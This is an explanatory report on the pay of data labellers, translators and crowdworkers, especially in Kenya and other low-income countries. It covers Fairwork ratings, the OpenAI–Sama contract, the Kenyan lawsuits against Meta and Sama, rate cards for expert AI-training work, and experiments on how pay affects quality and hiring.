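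Lars Hornuf and Daniel Vrankar (2022) looked beyond Mechanical Turk in *Hourly Wages in Crowdworking*, a meta-analysis of 105 wage figures from 22 studies and 22 platforms. Microtasks paid less than $6 an hour on average, and freelance work paid about three times as much before unpaid time was counted. Most of the studies ignored unpaid time, and those that counted it reported significantly lower wages. Hornuf and Vrankar recommend that researchers apply a correction factor when they compare wage figures that count unpaid time with figures that don't.

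For translators, the best evidence on low-income countries is Fairwork's 2022 survey, which asked whether people earned at least their local minimum wage.

| Where respondents lived | Translators earning at least the minimum | Transcribers earning at least the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 74% | about 75% |
| Asia | 89% | about 75% |
| Latin America | 94% | about 85% |
| Europe | 65% | 20% |
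| North America | 55% | 12% |

The pattern reflects differences in minimum wages more than differences in pay. A transcriber who earns $4 an hour is far above the minimum in Kenya and far below it in Germany. About a quarter of African translators did not report earning their country's minimum wage, which is worrying given how low some of those minimums are. Fairwork recruited most respondents through social media groups and translators' forums and chose them to cover a range of experience, so the percentages describe only the people who answered.

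Akeyo, a Kenyan transcriber in the same report, shows why some people are content with such work. She had trained as a teacher but couldn't find a teaching post, and she earned about $100 a week on GoTranscript, at roughly $2.33 for ten minutes of audio. She and her partner, who did the same job, together made around $800 a month, which she considered very good money in Kenya.

### What a missing Fairwork point means

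In 2022 Fairwork awarded its minimum-wage point to only one of the nine translation and transcription platforms, Translated. In 2025 it awarded the point to four of 16 online work platforms. For the rest, Fairwork could not get enough evidence, from the platforms or elsewhere, that the vast majority of workers earned at least the local minimum after costs. Fairwork states that a platform without the point may still meet the standard, so it is a mistake to read the ratings as a list of platforms that underpay.

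A platform can miss Fairwork's minimum-wage point for reasons other than low pay. Managers may not reply to Fairwork, and in 2022 only three of the nine platforms supplied evidence. Fairwork then has to rely on public documents and a few dozen survey responses, which are seldom enough to establish what the vast majority of workers earn. A platform also can't get the minimum-wage point unless it has already earned the point for paying on time and for all completed work. Appen showed Fairwork a minimum-wage policy in 2025 but didn't get the minimum-wage point because it lacked the first one.

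A Fairwork point for pay also doesn't always show what workers earn, because Fairwork accepts either earnings data or a policy as evidence. In 2025 Translated supplied data, while ComeUp, Elharefa and Terawork qualified after adopting minimum-wage policies. Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rewrote its terms while working with Fairwork and rose from one point out of ten to eight, but Fairwork warns that someone needs to check whether the new rules work in practice. Translated's data are also weak evidence of what African translators earn, since they made up only about 5% of its active pool in 2022.

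Fairwork defines "the vast majority" as at least 85% of workers. For piece rates, it calculates the lowest acceptable price from the average speed, with an allowance for slower workers:

fair piece rate = local minimum wage ÷ (0.83 × average number of units per hour).

The 0.83 factor comes from dividing average speed by 1.2, as the British government does for piece work. Measuring units per hour of active work leaves out time spent looking for jobs, which Fairwork assesses under a separate principle. A platform could therefore earn the minimum-wage point even if its workers spent much of the day searching for jobs.

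With $7.30 in place of the minimum wage and an average speed of 369 words an hour, this formula gives a fair piece rate of 2.37 cents a word, which is what the African project paid. The project's 20% margin over the average wage is therefore just enough to protect people who translate more slowly than average, so it can't also compensate for unpaid time and fees.

### Correcting a rate for unpaid time and fees

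A requester can reverse the calculation, starting from what the worker should keep:

stated rate needed = target wage ÷ (paid share of working time × (1 − platform fee)).

If the target is $7.30 an hour, translators spend 11% of their time unpaid and the platform takes 10%, the client must pay $7.30 ÷ (0.89 × 0.90), or $9.11, for each paid hour. The formula leaves out income tax because the target is a gross wage, on which an employee would also pay tax.

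The table applies it to the African project under different assumptions. The first two rows use the 10% fee from 2024, and the others use Upwork's current maximum. The last column converts the hourly rate into a price per word at the project's assumed speed of 369 words an hour.

| Assumed share of unpaid time | Fee | What $8.75 leaves | Rate needed to keep $7.30 | Price per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
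| 3%, as on Translated | 10% | $7.64 | $8.36 | 2.27 cents |
| 11%, the average in Fairwork's 2022 survey | 10% | $7.01 | $9.11 | 2.47 cents |
| 11% | 15% | $6.62 | $9.65 | 2.62 cents |
| 20%, about the level on Rev | 15% | $5.95 | $10.74 | 2.91 cents |
| 33%, as on Mechanical Turk | 15% | $4.98 | $12.82 | 3.47 cents |

Under the assumptions in the second row, the project would have met its own benchmark by paying a tenth of a cent more per word, or about $590 more for all eight languages. Matching the more recent average wage of $8.91 an hour would have taken about 3 cents a word and cost around $3,800 more.

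Fixed costs make the calculation slightly longer. Suppose a translator does a fifth of the text for $350, in 40 paid hours and about five unpaid ones. Upwork takes 10%, or $35. If withdrawal and exchange cost $6 and internet and electricity cost $10, the translator keeps $299, or $6.64 an hour. To find the rate needed, the team would multiply the target wage by all 45 hours, add the $16 in fixed costs, and divide by the 40 paid hours and then by 0.9, the share left after Upwork's fee. This gives $9.57 an hour.

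Unlike freelancers in other trades, translators can't always raise their prices to cover unpaid time and fees. In Fairwork's 2022 survey, only 24% of translators could set their own rates, and 12% had renegotiated a rate set by the platform or client. The African project also offered a fixed price per word.

An error in the assumed speed can change hourly pay more than any fee. Translators in the Fairwork survey reported an average of 500 words an hour, which supports the project's assumption better than Upwork's price list does. At that speed, 2.37 cents a word leaves $9.49 an hour after the 11% and 10% deductions. But the translators were estimating their own speed across many languages and kinds of text, often with software to help, and a reasoning puzzle in Tsonga is probably slower work. At 250 words an hour, the same price leaves $4.75.

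An Igbo translator in Nigeria, whom the Fairwork report calls Nathaniel, said the language-services company Lionbridge paid $12 an hour, or about 15 cents a word. Nathaniel refused jobs at two cents a word and called such rates "ridiculous". The African project offered Igbo translators 2.37 cents a word.

A team can pay for some of the unpaid hours instead of raising the price. If two of the five unpaid hours in the $350 job went on reading the instructions and making corrections, paying for them at $8.75 an hour would add $17.50. The translator would then keep $7.35 an hour after Upwork's 10% fee, before the smaller costs. Doing this for all five parts of the text in all eight languages would add $700.

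## What does the commercial AI industry pay for data work in low-income countries?

In late 2021, OpenAI agreed to pay $12.50 an hour for workers in Kenya to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Outsiders rarely learn both what a client pays and what workers earn for the same job, and these figures became public only because a journalist obtained contracts and payslips. Five years later, Kenyan labellers still describe earning a few dollars a day, while platforms advertise around $90 an hour for scientists and mathematicians living in the United States.

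### From the AI company to the worker

AI companies rarely employ the people who label their data. SOMO's *The human cost of Big Tech's power* describes how the work passes through crowdwork platforms and business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, which hire staff to do work for other companies. The AI company agrees on a price with one of these vendors, often per hour or per label. The vendor pays for offices, managers, sales and quality checks out of this, and may subcontract part of the job to a smaller firm with its own costs. The last firm in the chain sets the worker's wage.

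Subcontracting chains for data work can cross several countries. The African Content Moderators Union and Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, traced data work from 39 African countries. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies, most of the subcontractors they found were in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and only four outsourcing firms were in Africa. The clients included Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

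### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

To build a tool that could detect toxic text, OpenAI needed thousands of examples that people had labelled as violence, hate speech or sexual abuse. The tool would filter ChatGPT's output and clean the data for later models. OpenAI sent the text for labelling to Sama, a San Francisco firm with offices in Kenya, Uganda and India that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company.

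*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people did the work, mostly junior labellers called agents. An agent's basic salary was 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit and commission for speed and accuracy. Agents took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could make up to $2.

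At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Workers earning $1.32 to $2 an hour would have received $21,000 to $32,000 of the $200,000, or 11% to 16%.

A Sama spokesperson told TIME that the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and dedicated quality analysts, so the other 84% to 89% was not necessarily all profit, and each hour that OpenAI paid for may have involved more than one person's time. Even if every hour of an agent's work came with a full hour of an analyst's, the two would have taken home at most $3.44 between them, or 28% of the price. The rest would have gone on taxes, team leaders, overheads and any profit, in proportions that Sama did not disclose.

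By comparison, a freelancer on Upwork in 2024 kept 90% of what the client paid, before smaller costs. But the client had to manage the project and check the quality itself, and the freelancer had to supply the computer and workspace.

### Where the accounts differ

Perrigo took the contract price from documents, and neither company disputed it. The workload and the top of the pay range are less certain. Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and the passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said the target was 70 and workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. It declined to say which jobs paid the higher amounts.

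An agent's pay per passage depends on whose account of the workload is right. At $1.32 an hour, an agent earned 5 to 8 cents a passage by the employees' account and 17 cents by Sama's. The African translation project paid its evaluators 8 cents to judge a question of about 20 words. Those questions covered subjects like jazz concerts, while the agents' passages included descriptions of child abuse.

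OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. All four employees described lasting mental harm and said counselling was rare and unhelpful, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time.

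Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. In a separate pilot, OpenAI had also paid Sama $787.50 to collect 1,400 violent and sexual images, or 56 cents each. Sama said some of the requested categories were illegal. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. According to Perrigo, most of the text labellers moved to other projects at Sama and lost the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs.

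### Was the pay below the minimum wage?

Perrigo compared the agents' $1.32 with $1.52, the hourly minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time. This understates their pay relative to the legal minimum, because the $1.32 is after tax and the $1.52 is before tax. The $1.52 also appears to be the rate for people hired by the hour, while Sama paid monthly salaries, for which the Kenyan minimum is much lower.

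In the 2026 wage schedule, a Nairobi labourer's monthly minimum, converted to an hourly rate, is 57% of the minimum for labourers hired by the hour. If the same ratio applied to receptionists in 2022, the minimum for a salaried receptionist was about 87 cents an hour. The agents' basic salary of $170 for a 195-hour month also comes to 87 cents an hour, or $1.23 with the explicit-content bonus. So Sama seems to have set basic pay almost exactly at the legal minimum for office work, and the agents earned more than that only through the bonus for reading about subjects such as rape and murder.

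(The $1.23 is before tax, yet it is lower than the $1.32 that agents reportedly took home. Perrigo's figure must include some commission or assume a shorter month than 195 hours.)

### How the industry defends local pay

After the TIME article, Sama told the news site Quartz that it paid 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month, or $210 to $323. It described this as more than double the Kenyan minimum wage, well above the living wage, and comparable to $30 to $45 an hour in the United States, as BigDATAwire reported. These claims are mostly too generous:

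- A labourer's minimum in Nairobi was then KSh 15,202 a month, so Sama's range was 1.75 to 2.6 times the minimum. Only the upper part was more than double.
- The Anker living wage for Lake Naivasha was KSh 18,542 in 2014 and KSh 40,655 in 2025. Steady growth between the two would put it at about KSh 35,000 in early 2023, in the middle of Sama's range rather than well below it.
- Over 195 hours a month, the range is $1.08 to $1.66 an hour. Adjusted for Nairobi's prices, using the same rough index as before, it is worth about $4 to $7 in New York. Even 1.75 to 2.6 times the American federal minimum wage is only $13 to $19.

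The cash figures exclude benefits that Sama listed, such as meals, nursing and counselling. Sama also paid its staff a monthly salary, so they did not lose income between jobs as freelancers do. A worker may be better off with a steady $1.32 than an occasional $3.

Leila Janah, Sama's late founder, argued that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An employer that pays several times the usual wage can draw teachers and nurses away from work their neighbours depend on. But it is hard to believe that one company would have this effect in a city of more than four million people, especially by paying $2.64 an hour instead of $1.32.

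The project would still have been affordable at higher wages. Doubling the take-home pay of everyone on it would have added $21,000 to $32,000 to a $200,000 contract, plus tax. Vendors compete on price, so a firm that raised its rates by 11% to 16% might have lost some business. But OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion when the article appeared.

### What Kenyan workers report in 2026

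Many Kenyan data workers now organise through the Data Labelers Association. It wants better pay and benefits, mental health care, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements, which stop workers from comparing their pay. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, writes that labellers often earn "just a few dollars a day". For a full day's work, that would be below Nairobi's minimum wage for a full-time labourer, which is about $6.40 a working day. However, Koebler's phrase is a reporter's summary rather than a survey result, and some people may earn that little because they get only a few hours of work.

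The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler about spending eight hours a day annotating pornography for a data-labelling company, then starting a second job as the human behind "AI" sex chatbots. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. An hourly wage doesn't account for that kind of harm, which can also reduce a person's later earnings.

Others describe poverty during or after years in the industry. *Life After Meta* (WageIndicator, 2026) reports that Edwin Mwaura has labelled data for eight years, mostly at outsourcing firms. For *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, Cockerell (2025) visited Mercy Chimwani, who had worked for Meta through an outsourcing firm. She was sharing one room of a half-built house with four relatives. The house had no electricity and let in the rain. These accounts show what the work can lead to,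 but not how common such cases are.

### What the courts have decided

Most of the Kenyan lawsuits concern people who removed violent or illegal posts from Facebook, not people who labelled data to train AI. Sama employed them in the same city, and the cases raise the same question of whether a client is responsible for the wages its contractors pay.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. He alleged unpaid overtime, unequal pay for equal work and unlawful deductions, according to a press release on the mailing list of KICTANet (2022), a Kenyan technology policy network. He also alleged that misleading job advertisements amounted to human trafficking. Sama called the allegations inaccurate.

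More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023, after Meta moved the work from Sama to another contractor, Majorel. They alleged that their dismissals were unlawful and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. Meta responded that it did not employ the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it.

The judges have so far ruled on who can be sued and on temporary protection for the workers:

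- In February 2023 the employment court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, explains that Meta's advertising revenue from Kenya helped to persuade the judge.
- In the larger case, a judge described Meta as the moderators' "true employer" at a preliminary stage, partly because they worked in Facebook's own software.
- The court temporarily barred Sama from dismissing the moderators. When Sama stopped paying them, it ordered the company to pay the back wages, according to CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages*.
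- In December 2023 the court declined to hold Meta in contempt, after an attempt at mediation had failed.
- In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop both cases.

None of these rulings decides whether Sama's wages were unlawfully low. In February 2026 the court again postponed a ruling in the two cases (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*, 2026). Another 30 former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In the United States, data workers have sued Scale AI and Surge AI, alleging that the companies wrongly classified them as independent contractors and did not pay them for some of their time.

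Even if the Kenyan workers win, they may not be able to collect from Sama. After the company stopped moderating content in 2023, it relied on data annotation, and Meta remained a customer. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies because Meta had ended its annotation contract too. Sama said its teams received "living wages and full benefits", Citizen Digital reported in *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees*. By November it was liquidating its assets and blaming lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors seen by Perrigo (2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

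The liquidation makes it far more important to the workers whether Meta counts as their employer. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, responded by calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The organisation argues that outsourcing leaves workers able to pursue only a contractor, not the company that benefited from their work.

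### The market for experts

The best-paid data work is now very different from Sama's. Simple labelling takes little training, so a vendor can move it to whichever country is cheapest, and AI models can increasingly do it themselves. To improve a model that already writes good code or passes medical exams, a company needs people who can spot its mistakes, and those people could earn good money elsewhere. Toloka's three tiers of workers reflect the same difference.

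AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates that AI training platforms post on their public job boards. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles. The table gives the lowest and highest median rates among the platforms for several kinds of work. "Red-teaming" means trying to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem.

| Kind of work | Where the roles are open | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
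|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance together | To US residents | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) |
| Law, medicine and finance together | Anywhere | $12 (Welo Data) | $300 (Surge AI) |
| Red-teaming and AI safety | To US residents | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) |
| Medicine and nursing | Anywhere | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
| Law | Anywhere | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
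| Finance and accounting | Anywhere | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | Anywhere | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| Work in English | Anywhere | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) |

These are a job board's own figures for advertised pay, and they don't show how many people got the work or for how many hours. They also provide little information about pay in low-income countries, because the rate card lists roles open to Americans separately but doesn't break rates down by the worker's country. AITraining.jobs attributes part of the 25-fold gap between Surge AI and Welo Data to their hiring in different places.

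The board also evidently leaves out jobs at the lower end of the market, like the ones at Sama. Even its lowest rate, $12 an hour, is almost ten times the Nairobi labourer's minimum of $1.24.

Experts in lower-income countries do not necessarily earn American rates. The BanTMedQA physicians in Bangladesh averaged roughly $3 to $3.70 an hour, while the lowest-paying platform for medicine and nursing on the rate card advertises $37. The Bangladeshi project had a research budget and a local benchmark, so it isn't typical of what companies pay, but the tenfold gap shows how much location can still affect doctors' pay.

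### India, the Philippines and Karya's higher floor

Evidence from other low-income countries is thinner and often older. In 2023, the Washington Post interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who worked on Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, and 34 said the company had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. Many earned less than the local minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day. Scale AI said payment problems were very rare. Commercial work in a scarce language can pay far more than labelling. For example, Lionbridge's rate for Igbo translation was $12 an hour.

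Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, set out to show that a vendor could pay much more. It sells speech and text data in Indian languages to technology companies and researchers, and much of the work is reading sentences aloud into a phone. When TIME profiled it in 2023, Karya said it paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. It also gave workers a share of the proceeds whenever it resold data they made.

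Karya's $5 an hour is roughly 4 to 18 times India's minimum wage, depending on which minimum one uses. The national floor of 178 rupees a day comes to about 27 cents an hour at the 2023 exchange rate, which gives the higher multiple. But that floor was advisory, and the minimums employers had to pay were usually much higher. From October 2024, for example, the central government's rate for unskilled construction workers in large cities was 783 rupees a day, or about $1.17 an hour, which gives a multiple of a little over four. Many of Karya's workers live in villages, where wages are lower, so the true multiple for them probably lies between the two.

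Four times the minimum is still very good pay, and $5 is two and a half times the $2 that Sama's analysts could take home. But the $5 is Karya's own figure, and the hourly rate for work like recording sentences depends on how quickly people are expected to finish. Karya also limited each person to about $1,500, roughly the average annual income in India, so that more people could take part. At $5 an hour, a worker would reach that limit in 300 hours, which is less than two months of full-time work. Karya therefore offers a large one-off supplement to a household's income, while the work at Sama was a low-paid job.

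### Vendors and researchers compared

Research teams don't always pay better than vendors. The table puts the commercial figures next to research pay from earlier sections.

| Worker and employer | Pay per hour | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sama agents, Kenya, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $1.44 after tax | Payslips and interviews |
| Sama workers on the same project | $1.46 to $3.74 after tax | Company statement |
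| GENDIS annotators, Kenya | $1.31 to $1.74 | Published daily rates, assuming eight hours |
| GENDIS annotators, India | $0.55 | Published daily rate, assuming eight hours |
| Karya workers, India, 2023 | At least $5 | Company statement |
| Kenyan speech contributors | $5.50 to $9 | Estimate from the published price |
| African translation project | $8.75, or about $7 after unpaid time and fees | Published price and an assumed speed |

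The Kenyans who labelled YouTube comments for GENDIS earned about the same per hour as the Sama agents whose pay caused an international scandal. The Indian students on the project earned less than half as much, about a ninth of Karya's stated minimum. The GENDIS task was much shorter and less disturbing than Sama's, but the students' hourly pay was the lowest in the table, even though the project followed its institution's rules.

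## Does higher pay improve the data, reduce hiring or help the workers?

Paying more gets people to do more data work, but in experiments, raising the same workers' pay has done little to make them more accurate. Higher pay also affects who gets the work. When a freelance marketplace imposed minimum wages on some of its clients, those clients hired almost as many people as before, but for fewer hours, and favoured freelancers who already earned more. In Nairobi, people whom researchers trained and referred for a data job later earned 37% more than similar applicants who received neither the training nor the referral. But that trial compared having a good chance of the job with not having one, so it provides little evidence about what the job should pay.

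### More work, but seldom better work

In 2009 Yahoo researchers Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran a well-known test of whether higher pay improves the quality of crowdwork. They had 611 people on Mechanical Turk put sets of traffic-camera pictures into chronological order. Some people earned only a small fixed fee, and others earned an extra one, five or ten cents for each set. Those on higher rates sorted more sets but were no more accurate.

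Mason and Watts put this down to anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first figure one sees. People on higher rates also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. The Pennsylvania Gazette, a university magazine, reported a lecture in which Watts used the data to question whether big bonuses improve bankers' work or higher salaries improve teachers'. Those jobs are very different from the experiment's task, which paid up to ten cents for work with traffic-camera images. Salaries also influence who becomes a teacher, which the experiment couldn't measure.

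In a second experiment, on word puzzles, the payment scheme mattered more than the amount. Mason and Watts paid some people for each word found and others only for each puzzle finished. The second scheme, a quota, produced better work for less money. That might appeal to requesters, but under the quota a worker who finds all but one of the words earns nothing for the puzzle.

Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, tested bonuses that workers earned only for good work. The size of the bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, they worked better on the second if its bonus was higher than the first task's, and worse if it was lower. This fits the anchoring explanation, in which workers judge the second bonus against the first.

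Other researchers did find that pay affects quality. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, tested several ways of paying Mechanical Turk workers who take part in legal scholars' studies. Both the level and structure of pay substantially affected workers' effort and attention.

*The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) compared workers in the United States and India. According to readers' comments collected by Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, pay affected quality once it was close to the minimum wage, and workers gave money as their main reason for being on the platform. Such comments are weak evidence, but they suggest a way to reconcile the results. The earlier experiments may have compared one very low rate with another, in which case they couldn't show what happens when pay is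 high enough to be worth working for.

### Why accuracy is hard to buy

Higher pay doesn't give workers knowledge they lack. A translator who doesn't know the Tsonga word for a medical condition won't learn it just because the rate per word has doubled. Extra effort helps mainly on tasks that workers do better when they take longer, such as proofreading. It helps much less on tasks that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether a sentence would sound odd to a typical speaker.

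Workers may also be careful already, even at low rates, because a rejection can cost them future jobs as well as the fee.

A piece rate rewards speed however high it is set. The African translation project paid its evaluators 8 cents a question, so they had to answer each one in about 39 seconds to earn the $7.30 hourly benchmark. At 16 cents they could have taken 78 seconds and earned the same hourly wage, or kept up the old pace and earned $14.60 an hour. A team that wants people to take 78 seconds could pay by the hour or set a minimum time per question, and it would get more care for its money than by raising the piece rate alone.

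These quality experiments were also run before workers could have a language model do the work. An annotator paid by the unit can now paste a question into a chatbot, and a higher piece rate makes this more profitable. Higher pay might still help indirectly, because annotators have more to lose by cheating a client who pays well, but none of these experiments tested this.

The experiments had people sort pictures, solve puzzles and answer surveys, but a good translator of a rare language is much harder to replace than a picture sorter. The strongest quality argument for paying translators more is probably that it lets a team recruit people who would otherwise turn the job down, such as the Igbo translator in Nigeria who refused work at two cents a word.

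### A minimum wage for some clients

*Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (Horton, 2017) analysed a much larger experiment on an online marketplace for freelancers. The description fits oDesk, which later became Upwork, though Horton doesn't name it. Of 159,656 openings for hourly jobs, the platform left about three quarters unchanged and randomly assigned the rest minimum wages of $2, $3 or $4 an hour.

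When a freelancer bid below the minimum, the website asked for a higher bid and held the application until the freelancer made one. Neither the clients nor the freelancers knew about the experiment. The number of applicants hardly changed, so the clients had much the same people to choose from, at higher prices.

The effects were largest in low-paid work. The table gives approximate changes compared with jobs with no minimum wage. "Low-wage jobs" are those Horton's model predicted would pay $5 an hour or less. Administrative jobs include data entry and web research.

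| Minimum wage | Chance that the client hired anyone, low-wage jobs | Hourly pay of those hired, administrative jobs | Hours worked, administrative jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2.5% lower | 15% higher | Over 15% lower |
| $3 | 5% lower | 25% higher | 20% lower |
| $4 | 10% lower | Almost 40% higher | 20% lower |

At the $3 minimum, the hourly wage was 25% higher and hours were 20% lower, so clients spent about as much on each administrative job as before (1.25 × 0.80 = 1.00).

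Employers needed fewer hours partly because they hired better workers. In low-wage jobs with a $4 minimum, the people hired had earned about 15% more per hour in the past than those hired without a minimum. Horton estimates that this switch accounts for about half the fall in hours. He doubts that higher pay also made people work harder, citing a field experiment with 266 data-entry workers on a similar platform. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016) found that higher wages alone did not raise these workers' productivity, but an unexpected raise after they had accepted the job did.

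As employers switched to better workers, the mix of countries they hired from changed modestly. In low-wage jobs without a minimum, 21% of the people hired were in Bangladesh and 7% in the United States. The $4 minimum lowered Bangladesh's share by about 2.5 percentage points and raised the American share by about three. The shares of India and the Philippines did not change measurably, and minimums of $2 or $3 did not measurably change any country's share. So the freelancers who lost out were mostly the cheaper ones within each country.

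### The platform-wide floor of $3

After the experiment, the platform imposed a $3 minimum on all hourly jobs. Horton compared the weeks before and after with the same weeks a year earlier. Hourly pay rose by 10% to 15% and hours fell by about 6%. Clients were no less likely to fill a job they had posted.

Before the change, freelancers who had been bidding between $2 and $3 got about one job for every 67 applications. Afterwards their chance of success fell by more than half, to fewer than one job for every 130 applications. They did not leave the platform or apply less than others, but Horton followed them for only two weeks.

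In the version published in 2025, Horton reports another drawback, a large fall in the number of jobs posted that would have paid less than the minimum. The steady hiring rate does not reflect this loss because it counts only jobs that clients still posted, so a minimum wage can look harmless in hiring statistics even as some of the lowest-paid work disappears.

For someone in a low-income country, a minimum of $3 an hour is substantial. It is more than twice the hourly minimum for a labourer in Nairobi and slightly above the living tariff of $2.80 for a translator there in the invented example. The experiment shows that clients will pay $3, but that they may hire someone other than the person who used to do the job for $2.

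The floor also covered only hourly contracts, so a floor like this wouldn't have applied to the African translation project, which paid by the word. Horton found no sign that clients switched to fixed-price jobs to avoid the floor.

### Monopsony on Mechanical Turk

Economists call an employer's power to set wages monopsony. The word originally meant a market with a single buyer, but an employer with thousands of competitors can also have this power if few workers leave when it cuts pay. Economists usually measure it by the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in the number of willing workers when one employer changes its pay by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market this elasticity would be very large, because everyone would leave an employer that paid slightly less than the rest.

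*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the elasticity of labour supply to a requester on Mechanical Turk is about 0.1. This means a requester who paid 10% less would lose only about 1% of its workers, as VoxEU's *Monopsony in online labour markets* explains for general readers.

The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they measured how long more than 640,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 stayed up. Because well-paid tasks tend to be longer or harder, they used machine learning on the task descriptions and other details to compare similar tasks at different pay. Batches with a 10% higher reward filled only about 0.8% faster.

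They also reanalysed five experiments in which other researchers, or members of their own team, had varied pay at random. Three of these used a "honeypot" design. The experimenters posted a simple task at one price and asked workers whether they would like to hear about future work. They divided those who said yes into random groups and offered each group the same new task at a different price, which the other groups couldn't see. The 2018 working paper by Dube and colleagues gives the results of two of them:

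- When the new task was to judge whether a product review was positive or negative, 357 of 600 people accepted it for 3 cents, 351 of 600 for 4 cents and 371 of 600 for 5 cents.
- When it was to think of uses for a brick, 52% accepted for nothing, 58% for 5 cents and 69% for 25 cents.

These workers had all asked to hear about more work, so they were probably keener than average. Even so, raising the pay for judging reviews by two thirds increased acceptance by only about two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

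### How low elasticity keeps pay down

Suppose a task is worth $1 to a requester, and 100 people will do it for 20 cents. The requester gains 80 cents on each, or $80. If it cuts the pay to 18 cents, an elasticity of 0.1 means that one person leaves, and the other 99 bring in 82 cents each, or $81.18. Cutting pay remains profitable until

pay = value of the work × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity).

If the elasticity of labour supply is 0.1, a requester who sets the most profitable price pays workers about 9 cents for each dollar of value they produce. Dube and colleagues use a fuller version of this calculation that separates attracting workers from keeping them, and conclude that workers received less than 20% of the value they produced. Their estimate assumes that requesters set the most profitable price, which many academics pricing a survey probably never calculated.

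Dube and colleagues suggest that workers have different tastes in tasks, and that pay was hard to compare because the site didn't let anyone sort tasks by hourly pay. They think this justifies minimum rates on economic grounds, such as the one the Russell Sage Foundation, an American research funder, set for the crowdwork it funds. In the example, a floor of 40 cents would still leave the requester 60 cents per task, and more people would accept the work. Only tasks worth less than 40 cents would disappear.

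A research team on a fixed grant still gets fewer labels if it raises pay, however willing the workers are. Because labour supply elasticity is low, badly paid tasks fill almost as quickly as well-paid ones, so a team can't judge whether its pay is fair by how fast its tasks fill.

Workers seem to do better on freelance marketplaces. The economists Stanton and Thomas estimate that workers there get around 40% of the surplus from filled jobs. Surplus is what the two sides gain from a deal beyond what each could have had without it, so the 40% isn't directly comparable with the 20% of value on Mechanical Turk. Stanton and Thomas also simulated rules resembling traditional employment regulation and found that clients would post and fill fewer jobs, leaving both sides worse off. This is consistent with the fall in job postings that Horton observed.

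The difference probably comes from how the two kinds of platform set prices. Freelancers usually bid for work, while microtask workers can only accept or refuse an offer. The African translation project recruited on a freelance marketplace but offered a fixed price per word, so its translators were in much the same position as microtask workers.

### A data job in Nairobi

*Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) examines what happens to people who get data work. Sama, which later labelled text for OpenAI, ran a free ten-day course in digital skills for young people from low-income areas. The researchers randomly assigned 1,115 applicants to three groups. They offered 286 the course alone, 548 the course and a referral for a job at Sama, and 281 neither.

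About two and a half years later, the control group earned an average of KSh 13,440 a month, including people with no earnings. The referral group earned KSh 4,973 more, a 37% gain. Its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower than the control group's 30%, and its members rated their lives about half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain in earnings was 60% for women and 26% for men.

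Only about half the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice the group's average. The course alone brought no clear benefit. After 16 months, the course-only group was doing slightly worse than the control group, apparently because some people were holding out for technology jobs they couldn't get.

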